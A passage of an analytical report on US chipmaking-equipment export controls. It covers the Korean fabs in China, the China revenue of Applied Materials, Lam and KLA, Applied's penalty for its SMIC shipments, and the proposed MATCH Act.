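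So the daily paperwork changed less than one would expect from the revocation. The larger changes are the new licences' quantity limits and their expiry every December. Under VEU status, a fab that lost an etching chamber could simply order another. Now the company has to forecast a year's worth of parts and machines, and presumably has to apply again if its forecast is too low. Planning beyond that year is harder still, because a fab recovers the cost of a machine over several years but now knows its access to parts for only one.

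| | VEU status | Annual licence for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts and replacement tools | No licence or quantity limit | Allowed up to a set quantity |
| Upgrades to newer chips | No licence, EUV excluded | Stated policy is refusal, though upgrades are under way |
| New capacity | No licence, EUV excluded | Stated policy is refusal |
| End date | None | 31 December 2026 |

Even with VEU status, all three companies faced limits on adding advanced capacity in China, which they accepted when they took US CHIPS Act grants in late 2024.

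### Upgrades without new capacity

BIS's policy rules out upgrades, but Samsung and SK Hynix both confirmed to Reuters in October 2026 that they were upgrading their Chinese NAND plants in close consultation with Washington. ifeng's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026) relays the details from Reuters' sources. Samsung is converting Xi'an from about 200 layers to 286, under the internal name "Monami". It aimed to produce 5,000 wafers a month of the new chip by December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later. SK Hynix plans to move Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more. It has US approval for chips of up to 240 layers there and may ask to develop chips with more than 300.

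Reuters could not determine how much of the equipment for these upgrades the US had licensed. BIS may be interpreting "upgrade" narrowly, or it may have privately agreed to particular steps.

Samsung said it was neither expanding capacity nor building new facilities. The industry usually counts capacity in wafers, so the plant's storage output can rise considerably even if that statement is true. If each layer holds as many cells as before, a wafer with 286 layers stores 43% more than one with 200. A real ban on upgrades would slowly close the plants, because more layers lower the cost per gigabyte and a fab stuck at 192 layers would eventually be unable to match its competitors' prices.

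Both companies' spending suggests that they plan to stay in China. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported that they were raising equipment spending at these plants through 2027. SK Hynix's investment in 2025 rose 102% at Wuxi and 52% at Dalian, according to Ma. Some of that increase may have come from rushing to buy before VEU status ended.

### Dalian and the New York plant

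SK Hynix also wanted new capacity at Dalian. The plant has empty clean-room space, and the company applied for licences to fill it with American tools. Its California subsidiary Solidigm, which makes solid-state drives, gets all its NAND from Dalian. Solidigm proposed to build two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, an investment that could reach $100 billion over time, but only if the US granted the Dalian licences. The company argued that it needed the extra earnings from Dalian to help pay for the New York plants.

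AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report from early November, gives the fullest account of the talks. In late August Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. The officials seemed excited about the investment. Nearly ten meetings followed, and Solidigm redrafted its applications several times with the department's help. Commerce never formally refused the licences, but in late October Kessler was still saying that the US did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand capacity.

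The Treasury would also have had to waive its restrictions on outbound investment, and its officials said they would wait to see what Commerce did. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, told Reuters that nothing would happen "without a green light from the White House". SK Hynix and Commerce were also negotiating a separate licence to maintain its Dalian plant in 2027.

On 4 December, Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) first reported that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan. A later version of the story, published in China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026), added that Solidigm had ended its option to lease the site, according to the office of the county executive, Anthony Picente. The company said it was still looking at sites worldwide. On the day of the report, the US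 still had not granted the extra licences for Dalian.

The office of New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters. Solidigm had made the licences a condition, so the delay was enough to stop the project, but it is much less clear that approval would have saved it. One of Reuters' sources said a slowdown in the NAND market had contributed. TrendForce reported that prices fell across all NAND products in November, ending a rally of about a year, and forecast that supply would exceed demand in 2027. Picente also mentioned a federal tax credit due to expire at the end of the year. A company about to commit $45 billion to NAND therefore had reason to hesitate that month even with the licences. The forecast of oversupply also weakens the case for filling Dalian's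 empty space.

### Testing Chinese tools

SK Hynix and Samsung have also reportedly looked at Chinese machines in case American ones become unavailable. Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026) cited three people who said both companies were evaluating etching tools from Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai toolmaker, for their Chinese plants. Two of the sources said the tests began about two years earlier. The companies worried that Washington might restrict the servicing and repair of Western machines already in the plants, and wanted a fallback for maintaining and upgrading existing lines.

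Samsung denied testing or considering AMEC equipment for its China factory. SK Hynix declined to comment. The tests had not led to a decision on wider use, so American toolmakers had not yet lost any known orders because of them. The tests could still help AMEC, because other chipmakers would take approval from Samsung or SK Hynix as strong evidence that its machines work.

A month earlier, Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, had described what looks like the opposite policy. Both companies were reportedly cutting their reliance on Chinese suppliers and gradually replacing some Chinese-made tools with Korean and American ones. Both reports may be right, since a company could keep Chinese tools in reserve for its plants in China while removing them from its supply chain elsewhere in case the US starts to penalise their use.

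### Should the owner matter?

The first argument for treating these fabs differently is that they supply much of the world's memory. Samsung makes roughly a third of the world's NAND, and its Xi'an fab alone makes about an eighth of the world total. If the fab suddenly lost access to parts, the price of phones and data-centre drives would rise everywhere, including in the United States. When BIS widened VEU status in 2023, Alan Estevez, then the under secretary, cited the US partnership with South Korea and the need for a secure supply chain, "particularly for memory chips".

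The other main argument is that an allied owner poses less military risk. Samsung and SK Hynix have commercial reasons to keep their methods from Chinese competitors, and VEU status gave US officials a say over their customers. These safeguards protect know-how better than they keep memory chips from Chinese buyers. Samsung and SK Hynix together held about half of China's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, ifeng reported, citing the research firm Omdia. YMTC had 38.5%, up from 28% in 2025, so restricting the Korean plants could push more customers to YMTC.

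Critics of the exemptions point out that the machines and the people who run them are in China, whoever owns the fabs. Local engineers can change employers, and Beijing could take over the plants in a crisis. In 2023, South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with stealing blueprints to copy a Samsung plant at a site 1.5 kilometres from the Xi'an fab. He denied the charge, and the copy was never built. The case shows that the risk is more than theoretical, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much knowledge has leaked from the foreign-owned fabs.

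The exemptions also fit awkwardly with BIS's decision in 2022 to base the controls on the kind of chip a fab makes. By that standard, a 128-layer fab is a concern whoever owns it, yet a Chinese owner faces a presumption of denial for the same rubber seal that Samsung could buy freely. The distinction is uneven but workable, because suppliers can check who owns a fab.

In 2025, BIS objected that the VEU privilege was unfair to American companies. It said that no US-owned fab had the privilege and that the revocation put the foreign companies "on par with their competitors". This argument is weak if it refers to fabs in China, since Micron, the American memory maker, packages chips there but makes no wafers. It is stronger if it means that Micron has to compete with Korean companies that can produce in China at lower cost.

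China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) called the revocation of this special treatment selfish, although Chinese chipmakers had never had it. The ministry urged Washington to reverse the decision and promised "necessary measures" to protect companies' interests. South Korea's industry ministry said it had stressed to Washington how much the global supply chain depended on these plants running steadily, and that it would keep negotiating to limit the damage.

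Annual licences also give Washington new leverage over its allies' companies every December. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that the US risks imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs, and notes that Chinese state media have used the Dalian dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. That pressure has continued since the New York plan collapsed. On the day news of the collapse broke, President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% on companies that do not set up production in the United States, according to a Korea Herald report that Ma cites.

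## Sales of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA

Before October 2022, China supplied more than a quarter of the revenue of each of the three American toolmakers. Its share was 28% at Applied Materials in fiscal 2022, and 30% at Lam Research and 31% at KLA in the quarter to September 2022. These shares cover sales to all plants in China, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

Applied has the widest range of products. Besides deposition and etching tools, it sells ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its conductivity, and planarization tools, which polish a layer flat before the fab builds the next one. Lam depends more on memory, which accounted for 52% of its machine sales that quarter. KLA's inspection tools check both wafers and the masks that carry the pattern for lithography.

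All three companies also earn money from machines they have already installed. Lam's support business brought in nearly $1.9 billion of the company's $5.1 billion revenue that quarter, so a rule that stopped parts and servicing threatened this income as well as new orders.

### The forecasts of autumn 2022

Five days after BIS issued the rule, Applied Materials (2022) estimated that it would lose $400 million in sales, give or take $150 million, in the quarter ending 30 October, and a similar amount in the next. In November, Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2022 Earnings Call* (2022) reported an actual loss of about $280 million in the three weeks left in the quarter and gave a forecast for the year ahead. Lam and KLA had already given their forecasts in *LRCX Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (Lam Research, 2022) and *Letter to Shareholders* (KLA, 2022).

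| Company and date | Loss in the coming quarter | Loss in 2023 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied, 17 November | About $490 million | Up to $2.5 billion (fiscal year) | Machines and services, before licences and other mitigation |
| Lam, 19 October | No figure, but guidance would have been "decently higher" | $2–2.5 billion (calendar year) | Machines, spare parts and service |
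| KLA, 26 October | About $100 million | $600–900 million (calendar year) | Machines and service, before offering tools to other customers |

Applied hoped to reduce its loss to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, depending partly on how quickly the government granted licences. KLA expected to send some of the affected tools elsewhere. Both plans were plausible in 2022 because toolmakers could not build machines fast enough to meet demand. Applied had a record backlog of $19 billion, so it could sell a machine withheld from YMTC to another customer.

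KLA (2023) reported revenue of $2.98 billion for the December 2022 quarter, above the top of its guidance. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that by the following spring, KLA had received clarification from the government and could resume some shipments it had previously excluded.

### Why sales to China rose

The companies' annual reports give these figures for revenue from China and total revenue. Lam's and KLA's fiscal 2023 began about three months before the rule, and Applied's began three weeks after it.

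| Fiscal year | Applied (ends late October) | Lam (ends late June) | KLA (ends 30 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.3bn of $25.8bn (28%) | $5.4bn of $17.2bn (31%) | $2.7bn of $9.2bn (29%) |
| 2023 | $7.2bn of $26.5bn (27%) | $4.5bn of $17.4bn (26%) | $2.9bn of $10.5bn (27%) |
| 2024 | $10.1bn of $27.2bn (37%) | $6.3bn of $14.9bn (42%) | $4.2bn of $9.8bn (43%) |
| 2025 | $8.5bn of $28.4bn (30%) | $6.2bn of $18.4bn (34%) | $4.0bn of $12.2bn (33%) |

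Together the three companies sold about a third more to China in fiscal 2024 than in fiscal 2022. Much of the equipment went to fabs that made mature chips and could still buy most American tools without a licence. KLA told investors in April 2023 that makers of mature chips were investing more than it had expected, including in China. Chinese fabs were also buying ahead of further controls.

China's share jumped partly because customers elsewhere bought less. Lam's sales outside China fell from $12.9 billion in fiscal 2023 to $8.6 billion in fiscal 2024. Even if its sales to China had stayed flat, China's share would have risen from 26% to 34%.

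China's share of Applied's sales peaked at 45% in the quarter to January 2024. On the company's November 2025 earnings call, chief executive Gary Dickerson attributed part of the year's slower growth to several trade rule changes that had shrunk its accessible market in China (Applied Materials, 2025). Slowing demand after an earlier rush to buy probably contributed too. In fiscal 2026, AI demand lifted Applied's total revenue by 21% to a record $34.45 billion, according to 권's *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (2026).

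### What the rule cost Lam

Lam also set a record, with revenue of $8.22 billion in the quarter ended 27 September 2026. China accounted for $2.89 billion of it, or 35%, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026). China's share had been 26% the quarter before and 43% a year earlier. In the same quarter of 2022, the last before the rule, Lam had revenue of $5.07 billion, including about $1.52 billion from China. Between those two September quarters, total revenue rose 62% and revenue from China rose 90%.

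Lam could have had a record quarter in 2026 even if the rule reduced its sales. The rule's effect is the difference between what Lam sold in 2026 and what it would have sold without the rule, which cannot be calculated from the 2022 figures. Suppose the rule still reduces Lam's sales by $500 million a quarter, the low end of its 2022 forecast spread over a year. Without the rule, Lam would then have sold $8.72 billion that quarter, 72% more than in the 2022 quarter.

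Lam said in its filing for the quarter that expanded licensing requirements had limited its access to China and reduced its revenue. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every risk, so the filing is better evidence that Lam lost revenue than of how much it lost.

In 2023 an industry slump made the rule look more expensive than it was. Lam's revenue, summed from its quarterly reports, fell from $19.0 billion in calendar 2022 to $14.3 billion in calendar 2023. Sales outside China account for $4.1 billion of that $4.7 billion fall, and the rule had little direct effect on them. Memory makers everywhere were cutting their spending because people were buying fewer phones and computers. Lam had predicted in October 2022 that industry spending would drop by more than 20%, with memory a large part of the decline.

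Lam's sales to China fell by only about $0.6 billion, from $5.5 billion to $4.9 billion. If Lam's forecast of a $2–2.5 billion loss was right, other purchases in China must have offset $1.4–1.9 billion of it. The forecast may have been too high, because YMTC might have cancelled some of its orders in the memory slump even without the rule. Nobody can cleanly attribute those orders to the rule or the downturn, but the downturn clearly reduced Lam's total 2023 sales more than the rule did.

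Applied depends less on memory and did better. Its revenue rose 3% in fiscal 2023 and its sales to China hardly changed, despite the forecast loss of up to $2.5 billion.

### Applied's shipments to SMIC

On 11 February 2026 BIS announced that Applied would pay a penalty for shipping ion implanters to SMIC without licences. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) sets the penalty at $252,500,300 for 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022. These were 54 completed shipments and two attempts, involving equipment worth about $126 million.

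The 56 shipments by Applied Materials all came before the October 2022 rule, so they did not violate it. One, an attempted shipment, violated a September 2020 letter from BIS that required Applied to get licences for certain sales to SMIC. The other 55 violated the licence requirement that took effect when the US added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020.

Applied had built the equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to SMIC. After the 2020 letter, it sped up a plan to move the last steps of production to South Korea. Workers in Gloucester partly built the equipment for a SMIC order, then sent it to Applied's Korean subsidiary with the parts needed to finish it. The subsidiary completed and tested the equipment, then shipped it to China.

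Applied's trade-compliance staff reasoned that the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product, outside US export controls. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. BIS concluded that equipment begun in the United States and finished with parts shipped from there was still American. A foreign-made machine generally stays outside the regulations if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value. How a company divides its production between countries can therefore determine whether it needs a licence.

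The order accepts that Applied misunderstood the law but also shows how much the company wanted the sales. Losing the ion-implanter business at SMIC would have cost it $112–150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business more than $1 billion. In January 2021 a manager wrote that several competitors were "knocking on their door" at SMIC. Applied had licence applications pending at the time but went ahead without waiting for the answers.

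BIS (2026) described the penalty as the second highest in its history and the legal maximum, at twice the value of the goods. The penalty is less than 1% of Applied's revenue in fiscal 2025. The greater threat to the company is a three-year export ban, which BIS suspended on condition that Applied pays the penalty and completes two audits. Applied earned about 90% of its revenue abroad during the period of the shipments. Freifeld and Ward of Reuters noted that a criminal investigation into the shipments had become public in 2023.

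### Foreign and Chinese competitors

The competitors seeking SMIC's business illustrate the American companies' complaint that when the United States imposes controls alone, foreign toolmakers take the sales and Chinese fabs keep operating.

Japan and the Netherlands partly closed the gap with US controls in 2023. On 23 July, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, with easier terms for 42 countries and territories, not including China. On 1 September, the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition tools. Both countries controlled listed machines, but did not adopt the US licence requirement for every part bound for an advanced fab or similar limits on their citizens' work there.

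*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House select committee on China, found that buyers in China spent $38 billion on tools from Applied, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China accounted for about 39% of the five companies' combined sales. Most of this trade was legal. The committee complained that differences between US, Dutch and Japanese rules let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply. It recommended wider bans on tools and on the components China needs to make its own tools.

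That finding only partly supports the toolmakers' complaint. Judging by the fiscal 2024 figures in the table above, the three American companies received more than half of the $38 billion. Foreign companies had an advantage with particular customers but had not displaced the American companies in China.

Chinese toolmakers may be the more lasting problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published their shares of the world market for 2025 in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026):

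| Type of tool | Chinese companies' share of world sales, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Planarization | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 9.8% |
| Lithography | 0.2% |

Their share rose most over 2024 in ion implanters, the machines Applied had been anxious to keep selling to SMIC. It rose by 2.8 percentage points there and by 2.4 points in deposition.

Chinese toolmakers' shares of the world market understate their competition inside China, where they make most of their sales. If China buys 40% of the world's etching and cleaning tools and its toolmakers sell only at home, a 10.2% world share amounts to about a quarter of the Chinese market. Applied and Lam are strongest in the categories where Chinese companies are gaining, while ASML still faces almost no Chinese competition.

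Castellano (2026), in *Applied Materials Faces Market Share Test as Global Chip Equipment Spending Surges*, estimated that Applied Materials' share of the world chip equipment market fell from 20.0% in 2024 to 17.9% in 2025, while Lam Research's rose from 9.1% to 11.2% and KLA's from 7.9% to 8.2%. All three are subject to the same export rules, so the rules alone cannot explain Applied's decline. Castellano also found that Chinese toolmakers' revenue grew by an average of 36% in the first half of 2026.

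### The MATCH Act

Sponsors including the Republicans John Moolenaar and Pete Ricketts and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer introduced the MATCH Act in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. The act would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that supply tools 150 days to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If they did not, BIS could extend US jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain US technology.

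The original bill would also have ended the servicing of restricted machines already in China. Negotiators softened this provision, so companies such as ASML would instead need US permission to service the machines (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it, along with two bills on AI chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, approved it. Congress still had to hold its final votes. The defence bill has passed every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure to it improves the measure's chances, but measures can still be removed until the text is final. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got another chip measure removed.

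Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee, argues that China will use foreign machines to build its own industry and eventually drive ASML and others out of the market. Ricketts says keeping advanced tools out of China is necessary to hold back its domestic chip industry. Supporters focus on lithography because that is where China depends most on foreign suppliers. IO+ reported that more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs.

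The limits on servicing would matter most for those machines. A fab that lost ASML's support would have far fewer domestic alternatives than YMTC had when the American engineers left. Critics reply that Chinese engineers could take apart, modify and copy the scanners, and that a freeze on maintenance would push them to do it sooner.

ASML expects China to supply about 20% of its revenue in 2026. JP Morgan estimated that the proposed MATCH Act controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in 2024, before the bill existed, that US restrictions had become more about economics than security. Moolenaar's warning about market share partly supports his argument, although a Chinese tool industry would also be a security concern for Washington.

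The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the bill and calls it unacceptable overreach beyond American borders. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should negotiate export controls instead of having them imposed. When European officials complained, the White House described the bill as Congress's initiative.

China objects to the whole package. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, warned in July of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing could retaliate by further restricting exports of critical raw materials. In 2026 it adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If Washington refused permission to service a machine, ASML might have to break either American or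 Chinese law.
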